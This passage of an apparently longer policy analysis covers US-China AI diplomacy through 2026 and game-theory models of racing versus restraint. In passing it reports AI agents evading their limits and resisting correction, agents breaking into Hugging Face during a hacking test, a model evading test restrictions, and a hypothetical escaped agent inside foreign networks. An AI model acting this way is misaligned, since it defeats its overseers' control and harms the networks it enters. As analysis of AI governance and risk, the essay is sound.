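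The Chinese word for losing control, 失控, can also refer to dangerous knowledge. Version 2.0 of the framework uses it for the risk that extremists might learn from AI how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. That is close to Bessent's worry about non-state actors, so the two governments may find it easier to agree on this risk than on runaway AI.

| Meaning of "control" | How people could lose it | Typical safeguard |
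|---|---|---|
| Technical control of an AI system | An agent evades its limits and resists correction | Monitoring, circuit breakers, shutdown |
| State control of information | A chatbot spreads political material that the party forbids | Test questions and content filters |
| Control of dangerous knowledge | Terrorists learn from an AI how to make a weapon | Leaving such material out of training data |
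| Human command of weapons | A machine attacks without a human decision | A rule that a person must approve each attack |

Sheehan and Singer write that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a safety standard that prioritizes the regime's political security and requires developers to keep at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. A model could answer all of them correctly and still break out of a test environment, because the questions test what it says, not what it does with access to a computer.

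The meanings can also overlap. A one-click switch that stops a runaway agent could equally silence a chatbot that embarrassed the government. Sheehan and Singer say the party fears AI escaping human control, "and therefore the party's". An American official might support using the switch to stop the agent but object to using it to silence the chatbot.

When Trump rejects global "control" of AI, he means international regulation. That position is compatible with a call from Xi for human control, because a government could keep every AI system under its own command while opposing any outside authority over it.

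In September, Sun Lei, China's deputy permanent representative to the United Nations, urged governments to approach military AI cautiously to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. Several countries have given assurances that they will not leave nuclear launch decisions to AI, though Rendall and colleagues are not certain that every nuclear power would stick to this. Even a firm promise would not guarantee technical control, because a general who personally approved every strike could still be relying on an AI that had misread the radar data.

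Li suggests borrowing two tests that international lawyers use to decide when a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it trains or equips the group and also organizes, coordinates or plans its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. If the same tests applied to a company and its AI, OpenAI would not have had effective control of its agents, because it never ordered them to break into Hugging Face. It might have had overall control, because it trained and equipped the agents and organized the hacking test. If American agents broke into a Chinese power company, Washington could cite the effective control test to deny responsibility and Beijing could cite the overall control test to assign it, even if they agreed on what had happened.

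## When do rivals have a shared interest in restraint?

Two governments could agree on exactly what loss of control means and still race toward it, because each might fear its rival more than it fears runaway AI. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps show when two rivals would both prefer to hold back and when each would be tempted to break a promise of restraint.

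### A race between two countries

Suppose the United States and China can each race to superintelligence or hold back. Winning the race is worth 1 and losing it to the rival is worth 0. If either country loses control of its AI, both get minus 1. If both hold back, each keeps its independence and still gets many of the benefits of AI, so each gets 0.6. This is slightly more than the 0.5 that each would expect from an even chance of winning a perfectly safe race.

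If only one country races, it loses control with probability r and otherwise wins. If both race, they take more chances, and the probability of a loss of control is q. Otherwise, each wins half the time. The average payoffs are:

- Racing alone: 1 − 2r
- Racing when the rival also races: 0.5 − 1.5q
- Holding back when the rival races: −r

Nobody knows the real values of r and q, but three illustrative pairs put the same two countries in very different positions.

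| | r = 0.1, q = 0.2 | r = 0.25, q = 0.4 | r = 0.3, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Race alone | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Both race | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Hold back while the rival races | −0.1 | −0.25 | −0.3 |
| Best reply to a rival that holds back | Race | Hold back | Hold back |
| Best reply to a rival that races | Race | Race | Hold back |

When r is 0.1 and q is 0.2, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.2 each, although each would get 0.6 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mere promise to hold back is worth little, because each side gains by breaking it. A penalty of more than 0.2 for racing while the rival holds back would remove that gain.

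When r is 0.25 and q is 0.4, the countries face a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. Each would rather hold back if the other does, but would race if it expected the other to race. Each will keep its word without the threat of a penalty if it is confident enough that the other will too. In this example, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 60 percent chance that its rival will.

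When r is 0.3 and q is 0.6, joining the race adds so much danger that a country is better off staying out even if its rival is racing.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that America cannot pause because China won't. That reasoning would make sense in a trust dilemma, but a government in a prisoner's dilemma could use it as an excuse, so the remark does not show which situation he thinks the United States is in.

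### If defeat seems as bad as losing control

The example treats losing to the rival as much better than losing control. A government that expected its rival to overthrow it might value both outcomes at minus 1, which would change the payoffs.

| | r = 0.1, q = 0.2 | r = 0.25, q = 0.4 | r = 0.3, q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Race alone | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Both race | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
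| Hold back while the rival races | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Confidence in the rival needed to hold back | None is enough | 86% | 67% |

Holding back while the other country races is now the worst outcome, so joining the race is better unless it makes disaster certain. The highest-risk case becomes a trust dilemma. In the middle case, both countries still prefer joint restraint, but each must be 86 percent sure that the other will hold back, up from 60 percent. The countries therefore still share an interest in restraint, but fear of domination makes it much harder to act on.

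Katzke and Futerman give a similar example. The United States is about to build superintelligence, and its leaders think there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. They think that if they stop, there is a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead, ending in either a loss of control or Chinese dominance. If they consider those two outcomes equally bad, they will build it, despite the danger to humanity. But an agreement that cut the chance of China going ahead to 5 percent would reverse the decision.

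Leaders and scientists have disagreed before about whether to risk human extinction to avoid domination by a rival. The physicist Arthur Compton, considering whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed the sabotage threat known as MAIM. The three warn that officials who share the slogan's view might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

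### Racing to the Precipice

So far, the risk has been treated as fixed, but developers can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an influential model of that choice.

In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working as intended and a 30 percent chance of causing disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can easily win by cutting precautions when μ is small.

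Each team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The risk of disaster falls when skill matters more and when the teams dislike each other less. It usually rises with the number of teams. If the importance of skill (μ) is 2, enmity is 1, and nobody knows anyone's capability, two teams take full precautions, but with five teams there is a 60 percent chance of disaster.

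The surprising result is about information. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

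A race is always safest when no team knows anyone's capabilities, including its own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble on cutting precautions, while a strong team can be careful and still have a good chance of winning. If all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. The leader cuts its precautions until its nearest rival would gain nothing by cutting further.

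Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader's capability is 0.3 higher than its rival's. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To catch up, the rival would have to lower its own safety level to 0.3, which would give it a 30 percent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win instead, it has a 60 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.3, so the rival has no reason to take the extra risk.

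Sharing more information tends to make the race more dangerous. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge only when enmity is fairly low and skill counts for little, as in the fourth row of the table.

Washington and Beijing can't choose complete ignorance of AI capabilities, because companies publish test results and outsiders can try their models. The useful comparison is between partly hidden capabilities and open ones, and its result depends heavily on the theoretical model's assumptions. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager changed two of these, including by letting luck affect who wins, because research is unpredictable. Soviet scientists, for instance, had discovered that graphite could slow neutrons in a reactor but failed to use it in their nuclear program. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a model of two competing states, the one that starts behind can overtake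 by chance. When luck matters a lot, cutting precautions adds too little advantage to justify the danger. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is the most dangerous kind only when a small edge in capability makes victory very likely.

The overall risk increased when the model also allowed the loser's carelessness to contribute to a disaster. This version fits the US-China case better, because either country could lose control of a system. A developer that bears all the danger of its own shortcuts has a strong reason to avoid them, but that reason weakens when much of the danger depends on what someone else does.

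### Can rivals slow down together?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond if a rival changes course. Real governments can watch their rivals and react. In two papers about companies, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI developers. Society can safely handle AI up to a certain level, which rises steadily as safety research advances. If the leading developer goes above that level, both developers risk a disaster. They race when the risk is low and slow down when it is high. In between, either outcome can be stable, depending on what each developer expects the other to do. This closely matches the three cases of the simple game. But if one developer is ahead, slowing down means the leader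 pauses at some point while the follower races until it catches up. An American government might want to avoid disaster and still dislike an arrangement that ends its lead.

Hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain, because a cheater can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests the opposite because the teams in its model cannot respond at all. The argument for openness is stronger for two governments that can adjust over months or years, but it weakens if an intelligence explosion could settle the race before the rival noticed.

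*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models developers who cannot restart once they stop. Each suspects that its rival might be a fanatic who will never stop. They race until disaster strikes if they trust each other very little, and almost always stop if they trust each other a great deal. With moderate trust, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because each developer loses little by continuing until it sees the other stop, so neither wants to stop first. Very fast monitoring solves this problem because a rival can respond almost immediately.

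The paper quotes two company heads who say they would like to stop if others did. In January 2026, someone at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause that all his rivals joined. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". If both meant what they said, they see themselves in a trust dilemma. It is easy to say so in public, though, and their governments may see things differently.

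### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons to avoid a race. They call this the Manhattan Trap. They grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and they assume that governments understand this and care most about survival. These assumptions alone give a rival a motive for a preventive attack.

The same assumption makes losing control more dangerous and more likely. An AI that can defeat any army can also defeat the army of the country that built it. A decisive lead also requires very rapid progress, which would leave researchers little time to develop new ways of controlling each generation, and old methods might fail on much stronger systems. In the simple game, someone who thinks the prize is enormous should therefore be wary of assuming that r is small.

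Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could destroy the political system it was meant to defend. A company, an official or a small group that controlled it would have as great an advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners, and could use that advantage to carry out a coup. A race increases this risk because the project would be fast and secret, leaving little room for public oversight.

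A state racing to build superintelligence would get what it wanted only if it avoided war, loss of control and a takeover from within. If it had an 80 percent chance of avoiding each one, it would avoid all three only about half the time. Katzke and Futerman conclude that informed governments would prefer joint restraint and would race only if they expected others to.

This argument is a strong reply to people who want to race because they expect total victory, but a weaker one to people who expect AI to bring ordinary economic and military gains. Someone who wants American companies to sell the most chips and models could reject the idea of a decisive advantage and keep competing. They would have less to gain from victory, but also less to fear from a race. The danger of a takeover from within may also fail to deter a leader who expects to be in control.

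Katzke and Futerman are probably too optimistic about how little trust cooperation needs. In their payoff table, joint restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and holding back while the rival races 0, so a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. This supports their claim that verification could be far from perfect. But the middle case of the simple game is also a trust dilemma, and its threshold is 60 percent, or 86 percent if defeat is as bad as losing control. The order of the payoffs shows that both countries would prefer joint restraint, but how reliable verification must be depends on the size of the gaps between the payoffs, which nobody has measured.

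### Three risks, even for the winner

Rendall and colleagues sort the dangers of a race somewhat differently, into losing to a rival, starting a war and losing control of AI. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, and the third is new.

Racing for national security is itself a gamble, because at most one country can win. A race might also produce a Chinese superintelligence sooner, and fear of one is part of why some Americans support racing. Rendall and colleagues also think a race would divert money and time from safety research and make it harder for the two countries to collaborate on it.

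In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how these dangers change the choice between racing and restraint. They also co-wrote the triple-risk paper, so the two papers' arguments unsurprisingly agree. They start with payoffs that a supporter of racing might accept, then change one payoff at a time.

| Step in the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back while the rival races |
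|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A mutual race is more dangerous than it looks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation brings further benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The case for racing begins as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing while the other holds back. Making a mutual race more dangerous does not change that. But racing alone is worth no more than joint restraint once we account for three limits on the value of winning. A slightly better system may not be enough to dominate a rival, the rival could steal the model or attack the data centers, and a rapid intelligence explosion would make it harder for anyone to keep control of the winning AI.

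Only the last step makes restraint clearly better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation, perhaps alongside deterrence, would reduce the risks and give people more time to solve technical and social problems. That seems plausible, but it means their trust dilemma depends partly on cooperation working. If the two countries agreed to hold back but did nothing useful with the extra time, joint restraint might be worth 3 instead of 5. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also caution that only the order of their numbers matters.

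Rendall and colleagues point out that even if the two countries keep racing, neither wants the other to lose control, so each has a reason to share methods that make AI safer. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that stop people from using nuclear weapons without authorization.

However, sharing such methods could also encourage racing. In the simple game, suppose new safety methods move the countries from the middle case to the low-risk one. If they were already racing, each gains, because the payoff from a mutual race rises from -0.1 to 0.2. But if they had trusted each other and held back, each now has a reason to race, and their payoffs could fall from 0.6 to 0.2. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, faster safety progress encourages restraint, because a developer that pauses has a shorter wait. Shared safety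 research is probably still worthwhile for countries that already compete, but it cannot replace an agreement about speed.

### The case for keeping a lead

The best argument for racing starts from the risk that people could lose control of AI. Suppose a cautious country would run a 10 percent risk of this and a reckless one would run a 40 percent risk. If the reckless country is determined to race and the cautious one stops, everyone faces the 40 percent risk. If the cautious country can instead stay far enough ahead to finish carefully, the risk falls to 10 percent.

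Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of this argument in 2024, writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" because the United States could use part of that lead to work on safety during an intelligence explosion. It could also use its strength to set up an international safety regime. If AI systems also sped up safety research, even a few months might produce as much progress as years of ordinary work.

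*Racing to the Precipice* gives this argument some support. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. In the earlier example, the leader would take full precautions if its lead grew from 0.3 to 0.5, or if enmity instead fell from 0.5 to 0.3.

Supporters of racing also argue that safety researchers need advanced models to study, so a slowdown would delay their work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that researchers also need time with each generation. If a race doubles the speed of AI progress, they get half as long to study each model before a stronger one replaces it. Laws and political agreements also take time, and better AI may not speed them up much.

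The cautious country may also become less cautious under pressure. Suppose competition raises its risk from 10 to 30 percent and the reckless country's from 40 to 50 percent, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is then 40 percent, the same as if the reckless country had raced alone, so the cautious country has improved its chance of winning without making anyone safer.

A large lead can also change the rival's behavior. In the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. They also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. People playing a simplified game are not governments, but the result suggests that a leader may gain time for its own safety work while making its rival more reckless.

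The American lead may also be too short to allow much safety work. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three competing companies as they advance from AI that can automate its own engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In an alarming scenario that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the race lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, the same advance would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent.

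If all three companies halved the share of computing power they use for research, they would finish only about four months later, because they would have more chips by the later stages. By Gan's figures, the chance of catastrophe would fall from an assumed 75 percent to about 65 percent at best. Four months is at the lower end of current estimates of the American lead. A smaller starting risk would need less time to fix, but if the danger is anywhere near that great, a common rule could achieve far more than a lead of a few months. Gan also finds that when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so its restraint achieves much less than a rule for everyone.

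Rendall and colleagues question whether the leading country would use its lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner assumed that the United States would care enough about safety to slow down as it neared superintelligence, and that China would neither attack first nor refuse American terms. Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration worries about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator in the United States. The administration has held back particular models, so it might also act on a clear warning, but giving up the lead would be a much harder decision.

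Each country may also think it is the cautious one. An American might point to the testing US companies do before releasing a model. After the Hugging Face incident, someone in Beijing could reasonably doubt that American companies are so careful. If both countries race because each thinks the other is reckless, the argument for a safe lead produces the close race it was meant to avoid.

The case for speeding up is strongest when a rival is certain to race and the cautious country is already far ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They think such certainty is unrealistic, partly because one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to follow. China does not appear to be sprinting toward superintelligence, and the American lead is probably measured in months. The case for speeding up is therefore weak, but that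 does not show that the United States should give away its lead for nothing in return.

### When the two countries estimate the risk differently

All these arguments are harder to apply if Washington and Beijing disagree about the danger. Suppose one country believes r is 0.1 and q is 0.2, while the other believes r is 0.25 and q is 0.4. The optimistic country thinks it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races whatever the other does. The worried country would hold back if its rival did, but since its rival will race, it prefers to race too. One optimistic country is therefore enough to make both race, even though both expect to do worse than they would under joint restraint.

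If the worried country instead believes that r is 0.3 and q is 0.6, it stays out and the optimist races alone, expecting a payoff of 0.8. This gives each government a reason to seem less worried than it is, in the hope that the other will back down, so public statements are a poor guide to what either government believes.

Even developers who all want to be careful can disagree about whether a particular system is safe. Rendall and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everyone. Suppose three developers each independently have a 10 percent chance of mistakenly judging a dangerous system to be safe. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 27 percent. Requiring all three to agree before anyone built it would cut that chance to 0.1 percent, but it would also let one overly cautious developer, or one rival hoping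 to catch up, block a safe system.

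## What have the two governments agreed so far?

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, then let them lapse for more than two years. By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to hold an AI dialogue, to set up a line for warning each other of AI incidents, and to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The US government says they also agreed to keep people involved in other military decisions. None of these agreements limits how powerful an AI either country may build.

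### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), the American team came from the White House and the State and Commerce Departments. The Chinese team came from six bodies, including the Foreign Ministry, the Ministry of Science and Technology, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office.

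The two governments published separate accounts of their meeting and no joint statement. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter article that reviews the history of the talks, finds no cooperation project or new rules in either account. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American controls on AI chips. Both governments still called the meeting constructive and wanted to continue the talks.

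Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* attributes the poor results to the makeup of the delegations. Washington sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials, and the talks drifted from AI risks to politics and trade. Geopolitechs reports that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. It infers that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to stabilize the overall US-China relationship, much as it had used climate talks.

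This explanation is only partly convincing. Four of the six Chinese bodies deal with science, industry, economic planning or the internet, so Beijing probably sent people who understood the subject, even if diplomats were in charge. A better-matched team would also have made the same complaint about chips. The two governments also disagreed about who should write any global rules. China wanted the United Nations at the center, while the United States would not endorse that and avoided words such as "rules" and "standards".

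Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, called the results of the talks modest in its April 2025 report, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

Biden and Xi reached a more definite agreement in November 2024, when they met for the last time, at a summit of Pacific Rim economies in Lima. The White House announced that both sides "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

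The Lima statement is narrow. It does not cover AI that detects incoming missiles or recommends targets to the person who makes the decision, and neither leader had to give up a weapon or a research program to agree to it. But it gave each government words it could quote back to the other. Little further cooperation followed before May 2026, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*.

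### The Beijing summit, May 2026

The Geneva talks did not resume after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Geopolitechs found his administration lukewarm about the talks and more interested in bargaining over chips and computing power.

Some prominent Chinese experts wanted the talks to resume. AI Safety China's *China US launch AI dialogue* reports that Zhao Hai, of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called for this at Davos in January 2026. A month later in Munich, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI. Shortly before Trump visited Beijing in May, the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, called AI safety a challenge shared by both countries.

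On May 19, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun formally announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. The White House had published its own list of outcomes two days earlier, in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), but it had not formally announced an AI dialogue when Guo spoke.

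Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the subject on television instead. When Fox News asked about guardrails, Trump said it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing", but added that "we want to have some guardrails". Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors". Such a protocol would help against terrorists and criminals, but it would not stop a company from losing control of its own model.

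The summit also created new boards to manage trade and investment. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* argues that the trade board was meant for less sensitive goods and left AI, advanced chips and export controls "outside the room". Four months later, AI entered the trade negotiations through a different channel.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

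In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would meet before Xi's visit to Washington. They met in New York on September 20, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. China's state broadcaster, citing a Ministry of Commerce briefing, reported that Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese side. The ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue within the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

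The officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent focused on creating a channel for incidents.

Putting Bessent and He in charge solved one of Geneva's problems, because both are senior officials who negotiate with each other often. But they are economic officials who are also bargaining over tariffs. Either government could be tempted to delay an AI safety measure to get a better trade deal, or to cancel an AI meeting because of a soybean trade dispute.

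Xi's state visit followed from September 23 to 25. At the United Nations that month, Trump rejected global AI rules. His rejection still allowed for an agreement with China alone, but it meant that Beijing, which would prefer to work through the United Nations, had to deal with Washington directly if it wanted American cooperation.

Expectations were low at the end of the visit. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said there were "no specific new AI developments" from the meeting (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The White House published its list of outcomes, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on September 25. The Chinese government's list, which appeared the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), lists AI seventh.

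*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's three sentences on AI. The two versions match closely, with a few differences, so the negotiators probably agreed on the wording beforehand.

| | American text, September 25 | Chinese text, September 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of the dialogue |
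| Their purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The dates differ slightly, since an October meeting would have fit the American text but not the Chinese one. The texts also differ on whether the dialogue already existed, but that is probably only a difference in drafting. In the Chinese-language version, the November meeting is the "next dialogue", which suggests that Beijing also counted New York as the first session.

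The difference in names matters more. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House says both countries agreed to the new term. The Chinese list, however, contains no such agreement and uses the ordinary word for AI throughout. The two texts should still cover the same systems, but an official who later wanted to avoid giving a warning could argue that an "SI incident" requires a superintelligence, and that none exists.

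Neither text mentions loss of control. The word "risks" could include it, but could also include fraud, job losses and chip smuggling. According to Xinhua, Xi proposed in Washington that the two countries continue their dialogue and work together to prevent the abuse and malicious use of AI. Like Bessent's interest in non-state actors, that proposal concerns misuse rather than loss of control.

Beijing seemed pleased with the result. On September 28, it called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

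### What the incident channel leaves open

Some commentators have compared the planned channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each government would have to tell the other. The September texts also leave several practical questions open.

**What counts as an incident?** The Hugging Face attack involved two American companies, and no Chinese network is known to have been harmed, so Washington could call it a domestic matter. Beijing could reply that the same agents might have attacked a Chinese company next. The governments may have to report every alarming test result if Kimi K3's evasion of test restrictions in Britain also counts, but if only serious damage counts, the warning may come too late to help much.

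**Who staffs the channel?** Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but they would not do the technical work during an incident, such as tracing a rogue agent through a power company's computers. The texts do not name an office on either side to staff the channel. The Chinese list also records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also reports that they will speed up this work. If an AI-guided drone strayed across a border, officials would have to decide whether to use the military line, the AI line or both.

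The texts set no deadline for a warning, and the governments haven't agreed when the clock would start. In the Hugging Face case, a duty to report the first worrying sign, rather than confirmed harm, could have produced a warning weeks earlier. The texts also leave out the companies, and a government can't pass on a warning that its own developers haven't given it.

The texts do not require a government that sends a warning to share technical data. Nor do they require the recipient to keep the warning secret, confirm that it has arrived, or hold off from retaliating while engineers investigate. Suppose Washington tells Beijing that an American AI agent has escaped and may be inside Chinese networks. Beijing would want to know how the agent works so that its engineers could find it, but Washington might refuse because the same details could help Chinese developers or hackers.

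The two governments may have settled some of this in private. It would be normal to keep the names of duty officers or the layout of the system secret, but secrecy about what counts as an incident would be harder to justify, because AI companies need to know what to report.

### Did the November round take place?

The evidence is thin. On November 11, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Bessent said the two countries had launched a new dialogue on AI. He could have meant that officials had just met, or he could have been describing the dialogue that the two countries had announced in September.

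Trump and Xi then discussed AI in person in Shenzhen. The September texts do not specify who must attend an exchange, so either government could say that the leaders' conversation fulfilled the promise. That conversation would be a poor substitute for a working session, because presidents are unlikely to settle practical details such as who answers the telephone. It remains unclear whether a separate November round took place, and no results from one are known.

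### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi held their third meeting of the year in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19, around the annual summit of Pacific Rim economies. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not discussed a definition. Without one, it is hard to know whether they meant superintelligence in the older sense or AI in general.

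Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting, so the two leaders were able to discuss safety without first settling the chip dispute. This had been less possible in Geneva.

Bessent made the most concrete claim about the Shenzhen talks the day after they ended. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) also quotes him from the interview as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

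A rule that people must be involved in any military decision would cover a small drone choosing which truck to hit and a ship's defenses firing automatically at an incoming missile. A rule that covers only major actions might allow both without human involvement. Bessent did not say which actions count as major, and a series of minor ones can start a war.

"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used in Lima. An officer who approved 500 AI-chosen targets in an eight-hour shift would have less than a minute for each. The officer would be involved, but might do little more than accept the AI's choices.

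The only publicly known wording comes from Bessent's description. By November 28, neither government had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). There is no good reason to think Bessent made the understanding up, since it fits Xi's repeated calls for human control of AI. But Beijing may have taken the conversation as agreement on a general principle, while Bessent took it as agreement on a rule about particular weapons.

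Bessent also said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, but that is too optimistic. A military that lets its machines fire without waiting for a person can react faster, so each side has a reason to relax the rule if it suspects that the other has. That suspicion would be hard to disprove, because someone watching a missile land cannot tell whether a person approved the launch.

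### How firm are these agreements?

The outcomes since 2024 differ greatly in how much they require of each government. A *statement* records what leaders discussed or hope to do. A *channel* lets officials talk but does not restrict what their countries do. A *shared norm* means both governments accept that some conduct is right or wrong, usually without any penalty for breaking it. A *binding commitment* is a formal obligation to do or not do something, worded precisely enough that others can recognize a violation.

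| Date | Outcome | Class |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Channel, which lapsed after one meeting |
| November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Shared norm |
| May 2026 | Agreement in Beijing to hold AI talks | Statement |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue | Channel, in use since New York |
| September 2026 | AI incident line | Channel, agreed but not known to be working |
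| September 2026 | Military memorandum on crisis communication | Channel, still to be concluded |
| September 2026 | Use of the name "super intelligence" | Statement, from the American side |
| November 2026 | "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Statement |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in military AI decisions | Shared norm, on Bessent's account |

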